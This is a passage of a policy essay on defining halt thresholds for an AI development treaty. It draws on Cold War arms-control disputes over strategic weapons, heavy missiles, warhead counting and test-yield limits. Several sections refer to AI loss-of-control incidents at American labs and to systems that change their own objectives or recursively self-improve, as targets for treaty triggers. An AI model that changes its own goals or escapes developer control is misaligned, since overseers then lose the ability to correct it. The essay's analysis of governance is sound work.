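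Several accounts of China's official reply are wrong about who said what. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States seeks technological hegemony in AI. According to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry had used almost exactly those words on September 9, three days before the essay appeared. It was responding to a September 8 advisory in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. Stan's article almost certainly quotes that earlier statement and wrongly presents it as a reply to the essay.

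The September 9 statement is a documented government position on what a technical term covers, which makes it more useful for studying definitions than a reply to the essay would have been. According to China News Service (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use, said that American companies' own research reports disclose distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of turning a normal commercial practice into a security matter. It also objected to the regional restrictions in some American companies' user agreements. The statement suggests that Beijing would resist any treaty that counted a teacher model's compute toward its student, and that its negotiators are already prepared to argue that a rule against such a common practice would restrict competition.

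On September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express. The state-backed newspaper Global Times accused the United States of using a slowdown to preserve its lead and called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Guo didn't make that accusation, though some later accounts say he did.

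Chinese analysts made the case in more detail. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, said in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would actually do so. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) that the leaders were turning a short-term lead into lasting barriers. In the same article, Liu Dian of Fudan University said established companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests, so the requirements slow their competitors more.

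Liu's argument would hold even if everybody involved were sincere, because a fixed compliance cost burdens a small developer more than a large one. But it would also burden small American developers, and the essay's first step applies to Anthropic before anyone else.

The claims about motive are unproven, and Americans make them too. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. However, Amodei disclosed on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that his company had slowed internal development, putting it at a real competitive disadvantage. These disclosures contradict Ma's prediction, though a six-week delay is short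 and only the companies know what they gave up.

Qi's experts also hold that both the American officials who reject a slowdown and the executives who want one aim to contain China. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge, and Trump had said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The experts' theory can't be used to predict which definitions Washington would propose, because it treats both the proposal and its rejection as hostility to China. The evidence from September suggests that the American government preferred to have no threshold. The executives' proposals show how American companies would like a threshold to be defined, which may or may not become the official position.

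### Permanent second place

Goldstein and Salib (2026) base their bargaining proposal in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* on the Chinese objection. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to use the threat of throttling China to bring about a mutual deal.

In Fearon's terms, the threat would make having no agreement worse for Beijing, and so make it harder to hold out. The controls would then be a bargaining chip, given up in return for restraint, but Amodei wants Washington to keep them while it negotiates. If the controls end when the treaty begins, B in the example accepts a gap of seven points that better algorithms might still close. If they continue, B accepts a gap that grows every month, and would have good reason to reject even a neutral definition of the threshold.

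The threat also supports the Chinese view that the throttling is meant to be permanent, which weakens the threat. A government that holds this view will not offer much to have the controls lifted. China's commerce ministry already promises "resolute countermeasures" against American action over distillation.

### What each side's wording would catch

On December 2, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore held a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, covers the opening speeches but not the dispute about slowing frontier AI research. The South China Morning Post reported that dispute the next day, and *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) retells its account. This account of the remarks is therefore second-hand.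 The speakers advise the Chinese government but don't speak for it.

Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "development is paramount". He wanted restrictions only on systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives without human involvement. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and markets should set the speed of development, and proposed strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated, was more cautious, warning that developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set.

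The American proposals have also become more specific since September. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles for legislation in the November sequel: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit against full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Faisal adds a 60-to-90-day wait before companies may deploy new capabilities, and authority for an American safety body to block unsafe jumps.

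As halt thresholds, these wordings would sort programs quite differently. The entries below are inferences from the wording, and nobody has tested them.

| Wording | Probably catches first | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit on AI that builds AI (Amodei) | Laboratories where AI does most of the research, now probably American | A program that advances quickly by distilling or by buying more chips |
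| Systems that exceed their design or change their own goals (Gao) | Developers with known loss-of-control incidents, so far mostly American | A very capable model that obeys a harmful order |
| Safety certification as in aviation (Gong) | Products that fail a test before sale | Models that a company or an army uses only internally |
| Duties on applications, not models (France, Germany and Italy, 2023) | Companies that sell risky products | The model itself, whoever trained it |

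Gao's wording shows how a sensible-sounding trigger can depend on who publishes what. Nearly every large model exceeds its "original design parameters" in some way, since nobody designs its abilities directly. The phrase would therefore stop everyone if read broadly, while a narrow reading would stop a program after an incident such as the one at OpenAI. Amodei says that similar, less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The American incidents are on record because American companies and evaluators investigated and disclosed them. A trigger based on known incidents would favor the state that discloses least, and Beijing could benefit without deliberately hiding anything if its laboratories looked less hard for incidents. Xue warns of a technical version of the same problem, in which the trigger goes off when the limit has already failed.

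The second half of Gao's phrase covers less than it seems to. If a model designs and trains a better successor but people choose the successor's goals, the model has not changed its own objectives. Gao's wording could therefore permit this kind of recursive self-improvement, which is the development Amodei most wants to limit.

Amodei's speed limit has the opposite gap. If it measured only how much AI contributes to research, it would miss a laboratory that caught up by copying. If it measured the growth of capabilities from any cause, it would count that laboratory but, like any relative cut-off, could stop laboratories that are behind before it stops the leader. A treaty that didn't specify which of these to measure would leave the most valuable part of the definition to whoever interpreted it.

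The deployment wait works against the country proposing it, at least at first. If only American companies waited two to three months before each release, the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 would shrink to five or six months for publicly available models. That weakens the claim that the whole package serves American interests, unless Washington expected to impose the same wait on Beijing later.

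The wordings do follow a pattern. The Europeans of 2023 and the Chinese advisers of 2026 were both trying to catch up with American companies, and both wanted rules for risky uses or risky behavior but not for the pace of development. A limit on progress would make it harder for those who are behind to catch up, while a limit on misuse would restrict everyone, so their preference is self-interested but not necessarily insincere. If China took the lead, its advisers would probably see more merit in limiting the pace, and some American executives would probably see less.

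### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

The American government now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, though researchers use the word to mean smarter-than-human AI. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to adopt the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) in *What's In A Name?* CAISI's new name reflects the change. Nothing on the public record suggests that anyone chose the term with a halt treaty in mind.

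The way the American government uses the word "superintelligence" could cause trouble in a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty drafts forbid the creation of superintelligence, and in the American sense of the word, that clause would forbid spam filters. No government would sign that, so the drafters would have to add a qualifier such as "advanced" or "uncontrolled". The qualifier would then be the real threshold, and governments would bargain over it.

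If the drafters kept the researchers' meaning of "super intelligence", American documents would become an embarrassment. An agency that announced it had deployed super intelligence to sort benefit claims would appear to have admitted a violation. Chinese diplomats would know what the agency meant, but they could quote the announcement whenever Washington accused a Chinese laboratory of a violation.

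The vaguer word could also help a state that does not want a halt. It could sign a declaration on "controlling super intelligence", then claim to have complied because it already regulates AI in hospitals and cars. Voters who thought the phrase meant machines smarter than people would believe the state had done much more.

Translation makes the problem worse, since the White House has changed the word and Xinhua has not. Treaties between the two countries normally have English and Chinese texts of equal authority. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China has joined and the United States treats largely as customary law, presumes that the terms have the same meaning in each text. If comparison shows a difference that ordinary interpretation can't remove, the reader must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose, but the parties to a halt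 treaty would be arguing about that purpose.

The Convention also lets parties give a term a special meaning if they establish that they intended it. Negotiators could therefore write their own definition into the first article, in both languages, and tie it to a metric and a cut-off. It would then matter little which government had chosen the term "Super Intelligence". But if the treaty's definition overrode the American usage, the American delegation would have to explain at home why it differed from their own government's.

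## How did the United States and the Soviet Union fight over what counted as a strategic weapon?

American and Soviet negotiators spent most of the 1970s writing definitions into treaties, and each government tried to keep its best weapons outside those definitions. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), held from 1969 to 1979, produced two agreements on offensive nuclear weapons, the Interim Agreement of 1972 and the SALT II treaty of 1979. Both limited the number of weapons, which differs from a halt threshold, but the choice of what to count was just as contentious.

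The two arsenals were hard to compare. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles, some of them very large. The United States led in long-range bombers and in MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. It also had aircraft in Europe and on carriers that could reach Soviet territory.

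### Reach or range

The Soviet delegation proposed defining as "strategic" any American or Soviet weapon that could reach the other side's territory. This definition would have included the American aircraft in Europe and on carriers, which negotiators called forward-based systems. It would have left out the Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, since they couldn't reach the United States. The American delegation wanted to limit only intercontinental weapons. It argued that the forward-based aircraft were there to counter those Soviet missiles, and that bargaining them away would break commitments to allies.

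Each definition used the same words for both countries but affected them differently because of their geography. A bomber with a range of 2,000 kilometers could reach the Soviet Union from West Germany, while the Soviet Union had no comparable base near the United States.

In 1972 the two sides avoided the problem by limiting only missile launchers. The Interim Agreement froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Including the submarine launchers each side started from (656 American and 740 Soviet), the American total was about 650 lower. In return, the agreement did not count American bombers or forward-based aircraft. It also left out Soviet intermediate-range missiles.

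Moscow kept pressing the issue. Its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said before the signing that the Soviet Union could build more submarines if America's NATO allies did, but the American delegation rejected this claim. According to a briefing for President Gerald Ford attached to Sonnenfeldt's *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, asked in 1974 for a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers until 1985, compared with 2,200 for the United States, to compensate for allied submarine missiles.

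Ford and Brezhnev settled on 2,400 launchers each at Vladivostok that November. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the first day records Brezhnev saying that the two sides had agreed to leave forward-based systems aside, though he and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained about them several times that afternoon. Ford offered to give up the American submarine base at Rota, in Spain, after 1983. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told Brezhnev that he would have preferred, strategically, unequal ceilings, with more launchers for the Soviet Union and more MIRVed missiles for the United States, because the last 200 American launchers wouldn't be very good. Ford said he couldn't sell that to Congress. The American side therefore took a definition of equality that it considered strategically second best but easier for voters to accept.

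The agreements also had to set a minimum range for "intercontinental" missiles. In 1972 the negotiators chose the shortest distance from the northeastern edge of the American mainland to the northwestern edge of the Soviet mainland. SALT II, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, gave that distance as 5,500 kilometers. A land-based ballistic missile with a longer range counted as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) whatever its target, which was convenient because nobody could verify where a missile was aimed. In an October 1972 estimate published by The Black Vault, a website of declassified documents, American intelligence analysts counted 120 missiles at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine as ICBMs because they could reach the United States, though they may have been meant for Europe.

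The line also left shorter-range missiles unlimited. The Soviet Union soon deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometers that carried three warheads and could hit any capital in Western Europe. It was essentially the SS-16 ICBM without its third stage. SALT II therefore banned the SS-16 and even production of its third stage, but did not limit the SS-20.

### The "heavy" missile

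The Americans worried most about the size of Soviet missiles, because a bigger missile can carry more warheads. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but it didn't define "heavy."

The American delegation proposed a definition of a heavy ICBM, but the Soviet delegation refused to agree to one. In the last days of the talks, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, settled for a unilateral statement, as his *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* shows. In it, the United States said it would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side. The statements published with the *Interim Agreement* (1972) include no Soviet reply.

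The American definition of a heavy missile would have kept future Soviet missiles close to the size of the SS-11, the largest light missile of the time. The lack of an agreed definition favored the Soviet Union, which was about to replace the SS-11. In 1973 it began flight tests of the SS-19, which fit into enlarged SS-11 silos, carried six warheads and could lift roughly three times the SS-11's payload. The SS-19 was heavy by the American definition, but the United States couldn't call it a violation because the Soviet Union had never accepted that definition.

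The two sides did agree that silos could not be "significantly increased," meaning by more than 10 to 15 percent over their present dimensions. This was more precise, but the text didn't make clear whether a silo could grow by that much in both width and depth or in only one of them. A silo that is 15 percent wider has 32 percent more volume (1.15² ≈ 1.32), and one that is also 15 percent deeper has 52 percent more (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). The limit also applied to the silo and not to the missile inside it. At Vladivostok, a Soviet general drew Brezhnev a diagram of how a heavier missile could fit into an existing silo by filling the gap under the cover.

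Brezhnev turned the complaint on the Americans, accusing them of using spare depth in their Minuteman silos to fit a missile that had grown from 35 tons to 120. He asked whether it should be called light, medium or heavy. Kissinger had said earlier in the meeting that American missiles weren't heavy, at least compared with Soviet ones, but he couldn't settle the question without an agreed definition. The newest Minuteman in fact still weighed about 35 tons, but the memorandum records no American correction. According to the Washington Monthly's *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, Semenov had also once been confused about whether the Minuteman or the giant Soviet SS-9 was larger. A Soviet general corrected him, then asked an American delegate to stop discussing Soviet hardware in front of civilians.

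In SALT II the negotiators defined heavy ICBMs by two weights instead of by volume. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight is the weight of what it delivers: the warheads in their reentry vehicles, the mechanism that releases and aims them, and any decoys. An ICBM was heavy if it exceeded, in either weight, the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed at signature. That definition is circular on its own because it depends on already knowing which missiles are light, so the negotiators named the SS-19, the missile that had caused the dispute, as the heaviest light ICBM.

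The two countries capped any increase in silo volume at 32 percent, the result of making a silo 15 percent wider. They also banned new fixed launchers and kept the ban on converting light launchers to heavy ones. The Soviet Union could therefore keep its 308 launchers for the heavy SS-18, while the United States, which had no modern heavy missile, could not deploy one in silos. Edward Rowny represented the American military chiefs at the talks and resigned over the treaty. In the Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, he put the resulting Soviet advantage at three to one in ICBM warheads and three and a half to one in throw-weight. He was a committed opponent of the treaty, and he compared only land-based missiles, where the American position was weakest.

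*Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a 1978 paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the terms had stayed undefined because Moscow had particular systems in development or close to testing. The timing of the SS-19 fits this argument well. American officials also stretched treaty language when they had a program to protect, although they did so after the text was written. In the 1980s, according to the National Security Archive, Reagan administration lawyers strained to reinterpret the 1972 treaty on missile defense so that the Pentagon could develop defenses in space.

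The two sides kept arguing even after they adopted better definitions. SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM and defined a missile as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from existing types. In the 1980s the Soviet Union tested two missiles, the SS-24 and the SS-25. It declared the SS-24 its new type and described the SS-25 as a modernized version of an older missile, but the United States considered the SS-25 a second new type. Whether it was new depended on the throw-weight of the older missile, which dated from the 1960s, and American analysts had to estimate that figure from old flight data.

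### Counting warheads that nobody could see

American satellites could photograph silos but not the inside of a missile's nose cone. Brezhnev complained at Vladivostok that once the Americans had detected one Soviet missile with three warheads, they assumed that all Soviet missiles had three. Kissinger replied that a missile with MIRVs would count as one MIRVed missile whether it carried three warheads or 23.

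SALT II turned this into a counting rule, which assigns an object a fixed value regardless of what it carries. If either side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if it carried only one warhead. A launcher counted as MIRVed if any launcher of its type had fired such a missile. The Soviet Union agreed to count all the silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk as MIRVed, where silos for single-warhead and MIRVed missiles looked alike.

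This part of the rule constrained the Soviet Union more, because it had tested the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 in both versions. But a rule that counts missiles and ignores their warheads favors whoever has the larger missiles. The 550 American Minuteman III missiles carried three warheads each, for a total of 1,650. The 308 Soviet SS-18s took up fewer places under the ceiling but could carry 3,080 warheads, since SALT II allowed up to ten on each. At sea the rule favored the United States, whose submarine missiles carried more warheads than Soviet ones.

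Under SALT II, neither side could test a missile type with more warheads than that type had carried in tests by May 1979. This gave each side a reason to test the largest load it might want before that date.

### Backfire and the cruise missile

At Vladivostok, Ford also wanted a cap of 200 on Soviet heavy missiles with MIRVs, and Brezhnev wanted a ban on bomber-carried missiles with a range above 3,000 kilometers. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the second day, Ford offered to accept the ban in exchange for the cap. Brezhnev refused, and they agreed to neither limit. Kissinger offered to bet that the Soviet Union would never put MIRVs on more than 200 heavy missiles, but it later put them on about 300.

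Ford and Brezhnev also left unsettled whether the limit covered only ballistic missiles. Ford had offered to count each *ballistic* missile with a range of more than 700 kilometers on an aircraft as one launcher. Brezhnev lowered the range to 600 and, when he summed up, spoke only of "missiles." The State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, which Kissinger handed to the Soviet ambassador in December, used the phrase "air-to-surface missiles." The distinction mattered because the United States was developing a cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low and isn't ballistic. If each cruise missile counted, 120 bombers carrying 20 missiles each would use up the whole American allowance of 2,400, but if the rule covered only ballistic missiles, they would use 120.

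The two sides also disputed a new Soviet bomber that the West called the Backfire. The Americans wanted it to count as a heavy bomber, while Moscow insisted that it was a medium-range aircraft for use around the Soviet periphery. In January 1976, Kissinger reported in *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger* that Brezhnev had given an official radius of 2,200 to 2,400 kilometers. When Kissinger asked what flight profile this assumed, a Soviet general only repeated the guarantee. The profile mattered because a bomber flies farther if it stays high and slow, refuels in the air or doesn't return. The Soviet figures implied a one-way range of at most 4,800 kilometers, short of the 5,500 that defined an ICBM. Even a hostile paper, the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), acknowledged that Western analysts had doubts about the aircraft's range.

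Each side had now moved toward the other's original position. In 1969 the Soviet Union had wanted to count anything that could reach its territory, and the United States had wanted to count only intercontinental weapons. In the dispute over the Backfire bomber, the Americans argued that it should count because it might be able to reach the United States, and the Soviets argued that it should not because of its intended role.

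Kissinger proposed trading 275 Backfires for 25 surface ships with cruise missiles. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told him the Politburo would never agree to count the bomber, because its sponsors had promoted it there as a weapon for the periphery. In 1977 the Carter administration offered to leave both weapons to a later treaty, and Moscow refused that too, according to a history published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

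The final text counted each bomber with long-range cruise missiles as one unit under a separate ceiling of 1,320, which also covered MIRVed missiles. Bombers could carry an average of no more than 28 cruise missiles each. A protocol covered ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles, but it would expire at the end of 1981, before the United States was ready to deploy those missiles. The treaty did not cover the Soviet Backfire bomber. Two days before the signing, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the Backfire intercontinental range, and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of these commitments, according to FAS.

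Opponents soon said that the assurance had failed. A list of alleged violations from the Congressional Record, in the CIA's online archive, put production at 32 to 36 a year. An error in the estimate could explain so small a difference. SALT II never entered into force, because the Senate put off its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both countries still kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States then openly broke the ceiling by equipping one more B-52 with cruise missiles than the rule allowed.

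### Two later exclusions

The INF Treaty of 1987 finally dealt with the SS-20 by banning all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whatever warhead they carried. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. Moscow had wanted to count British and French missiles and American aircraft, and Washington had insisted on covering only ground-launched missiles. This scope suited the United States, a naval power with cruise missiles on ships and submarines. But Russia later built its own sea-launched cruise missiles and legally fired them at Syria from the Caspian Sea in 2015. China, which wasn't a party, built up a large force of the kind of missile the treaty banned. The United States withdrew in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden ground-launched missile.

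New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted every deployed heavy bomber as one. An American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 50 of them would have counted as 50 warheads but could have carried a thousand. The negotiators used a fixed number because bombers don't normally stand loaded with nuclear weapons, so counting the warheads actually on board, as the treaty did for missiles, would have given zero. The 1991 START treaty had counted 10 warheads for an American bomber with cruise missiles and eight for a Soviet one. Counting each bomber as one favored whichever side had more room on its bombers, but both sides had bomber fleets to protect, so neither had much reason to object.

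### What carries over to AI

The superpowers rarely agreed on which definition was right. They settled most disputes by trading exclusions, such as forward-based aircraft for intermediate-range missiles, or the Backfire bomber for a lenient count of cruise missiles. A halt treaty could work the same way. For example, Washington might stop insisting that open-weight models count if Beijing dropped a demand to count the compute that American companies use to run their models. Neither government has proposed this. Such trades may also be risky, because the weapons left out of SALT (the SS-20 and the cruise missile) became the center of the next arms race.

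The fight over "new types" has a close parallel in AI. If a treaty lets old models stay in use but restricts new ones, a developer will say that its latest model is an old one with further training, much as Moscow called the SS-25 a modernized SS-13. Negotiators could adopt a 5 percent rule for AI too, but they would need a reliable measurement of the old model, taken before anyone had a reason to dispute it.

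The arms talks are an imperfect analogy for negotiations over AI halt thresholds. The ceiling of 2,400 launchers was the same for both sides, and each could take years to reach it, whereas a halt threshold can stop one country long before the other. The argument over the Backfire bomber lasted about five years, while the American testing center measured an eight-month lag for China's DeepSeek V4. If AI talks took five years, a capability in dispute at the start would be common by the end.

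Verification differs even more between missiles and AI. Satellites could count silos without Soviet permission, and a military that wanted to rely on a missile had to fly it in view of American radars and ships, so a rule based on flight tests worked fairly well. An AI laboratory can test a model in private, or skip testing it for a forbidden ability and use the model anyway. A rule that counted only demonstrated abilities would therefore have the same weakness as a trigger based on known incidents.

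Compute limits are closer to the missile case, since large data centers are visible from space. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, just as they couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried. Negotiators could borrow the MIRV rule and count every large data center as if it were training at full capacity. This would be easy to check, and it would most restrict the country with the most chips serving customers, probably the United States.

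The Backfire bomber is the better comparison for AI capabilities. The two governments could agree on how many the Soviet Union built each year, but they never agreed on how far one could fly, because its range depended on how the pilot flew it and only the Soviets had the aircraft.

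## How were nuclear test limits, cut-off dates and fissile material defined to suit particular states?

The closest precedent for a numerical halt threshold is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests with a yield (the energy released) above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The same limit applied to both countries, but they argued for years about whether the Soviet Union was keeping to it, because the United States estimated the yields of Soviet tests with a formula fitted mainly to its own tests.

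### Measuring Kazakhstan with a Nevada formula

American seismologists estimated the size of a Soviet test mainly from its P waves, compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth. The strength of these waves gives a magnitude, m_b, on a logarithmic scale. To turn a magnitude into a yield, the seismologists needed explosions whose size they already knew, and most of those had taken place at the American test site in Nevada. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the relationship for large explosions there as

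log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × m_b − 4.95.

In the years after 1976, the largest Soviet tests reached a magnitude of 6.2. For that magnitude, the formula gives a yield of about 630 kilotons (1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80, and 10^2.80 ≈ 630), more than four times the limit.

The real yield was much smaller. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains that the rock deep under Nevada is hot and possibly partly molten, so it absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits seismic waves well. An explosion of the same yield therefore produced a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan, and Evernden and Marsh put the difference at 0.45. Subtracting it from 6.2 leaves 5.75, which the formula converts to about 173 kilotons.

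From 1977 the US government applied a correction of only 0.2. The table shows how much depended on that number, and its last column assumes that the true difference was 0.45.

| Correction subtracted | Yield inferred from magnitude 6.2 | Largest Soviet test that would read as 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons | 41 kilotons |
| 0.2 (official from 1977) | 355 kilotons | 73 kilotons |
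| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 173 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

To look compliant under the official American method, Moscow would have had to keep its tests below about 73 kilotons, while the United States could test at 150.

Evernden and Marsh write that Defense Department studies had demonstrated the difference in the early 1970s, that the evidence available in 1977 pointed to at least 0.40, and that the government never explained its choice of 0.2. Evernden had produced much of that evidence, so he was not a neutral judge of how officials treated it, but other methods also support the higher figure. Surface waves, which lose little strength under Nevada, gave Soviet yields three to four times smaller than the uncorrected formula did, and a comparison of P-wave travel times gave 0.45. Neither study shows that officials picked the low figure to make the Soviet Union look guilty, though it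 had that effect.

### The accusations and the joint experiment

American critics of the treaty treated Soviet violations as fact. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) cites them in arguing against the treaty. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many exceeded the limit. Because the measurements are imprecise, about half of the tests a state conducts at exactly 150 kilotons will appear slightly larger. Evernden and Marsh calculated yields of 155 to 195 kilotons for the five largest Soviet tests. They suspected that details of the local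 rock explained the excess, and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.

The treaty already contained a partial remedy. Its protocol required each side to provide geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area. But the protocol would take effect only on ratification, and the Senate would not ratify, partly because it doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. The accusers also fairly objected that nobody could independently check the yields Moscow declared.

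The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 got around this. In August, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, which places an electrical cable in a hole drilled beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The stated uncertainty was a factor of 1.3. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, seismic estimates could be about as accurate once the site had been calibrated, and foreigners would not need to attend every test.

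A new protocol in June 1990 gave each side the right to take such measurements on the other's larger tests, and the treaty came into force that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment with making ratification possible. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test in October 1990, so no American team ever used the new rules on a Soviet explosion.

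An AI threshold would need a similar conversion, from a test score or a compute total to a level of danger. If evaluators fitted it to American models, the error would probably run in the opposite direction from the Nevada formula's. A compute formula based on American training runs would underestimate the danger of a Chinese model whose developer got more ability out of each operation. Inspectors would also underestimate the danger of a Chinese model if they tested it with tools built for American ones. Under an individual halt, both errors would let the Chinese program run for longer. American negotiators would then ask for a correction, and its size would matter as much as the difference between 0.2 and 0.45 did.

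The crushed cable measured the explosion itself, so it could be used to correct errors in the seismic formula. The AI case is harder in this respect because no comparable instrument measures how dangerous a model is. Two governments could run the same tests on each other's models, get identical scores and still disagree about what the scores meant.

### What 150 kilotons left alone

Most nuclear weapons of the period had two stages, with a smaller "primary" explosion setting off a larger "secondary" one. Evernden and Marsh infer from the pattern of tests that the primaries of both countries yielded at most 10 to 30 kilotons. They quote Richard Wagner, a senior Pentagon official, as saying in 1986 that the primary was the bellwether of whether a weapon would work, and that all primary designs could still be tested under the treaty. Designers on both sides could therefore keep developing new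 warheads, and they did so.

A cut-off like this appeals to negotiators because neither side loses much. An AI equivalent would cap the largest training runs but not the small experiments in which laboratories discover better methods. It would favor whichever state was better at turning small experiments into large gains. Scher and colleagues try to close this gap in the MIRI draft by restricting the research as well.

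The treaty's limit also did not take effect until March 31, 1976, 21 months after signature. Evernden and Marsh's chart of American tests shows a burst of high-yield explosions just before that date. AI laboratories would have the same reason to hurry if a treaty announced its starting date in advance, and those with the most chips could do the most training before it.

### From four pounds to zero

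In January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that decides by consensus, began to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Four of the five recognized nuclear powers wanted an exception for small experiments, but they wanted different limits. The United States wanted to allow explosions equivalent to four pounds of TNT (1.8 kilograms), Britain about 100 pounds and Russia 10 tons. Accounts of the French figure vary between 100 and 300 tons, more than 50,000 times the American one.

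The limits each country proposed reflected the experiments its weapon designers expected to need. States with less test data did not always ask for higher limits. France, with about 200 tests, asked for a far higher limit than the United States, with over 1,000. But Britain had conducted only about 45 and asked for a very low limit, probably because it had access to American data and had tested in Nevada for decades.

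China wanted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to allow peaceful nuclear explosions, for example for excavation. Other negotiating states objected that nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test, since the devices are much the same. In June 1996 China dropped this demand in return for a clause that lets a conference reconsider it ten years after the treaty enters into force. The conference would have to decide by consensus, so any state could block a change, and the ten years have not begun because the treaty is not in force. Article I, as reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and the last four words rule out the exception China wanted.

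The dispute over small experiments ended in August 1995, when France and then the United States backed a ban on explosions of any size. Britain, Russia and China followed over the next year. The ban had become easier for France and the United States to accept because France had announced a final series of tests in the Pacific, which it finished in January 1996, and a panel of American scientists had advised that very small tests weren't essential for keeping existing weapons reliable. China kept testing until July 29, 1996, less than two weeks before the talks ended.

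India thought that even a test limit of zero favored the five nuclear-weapon states. They could maintain and improve their weapons with computer simulations, laboratory experiments and data from about 2,000 explosions, while India had conducted one. India wanted the ban to cover non-explosive methods too and asked for a timetable for disarmament. It also objected that the treaty could not enter into force without its ratification, which it saw as pressure to join. India's refusal helps explain why, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts, the talks ended on August 9, 1996 without unanimity. The treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

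### The explosion that nobody defined

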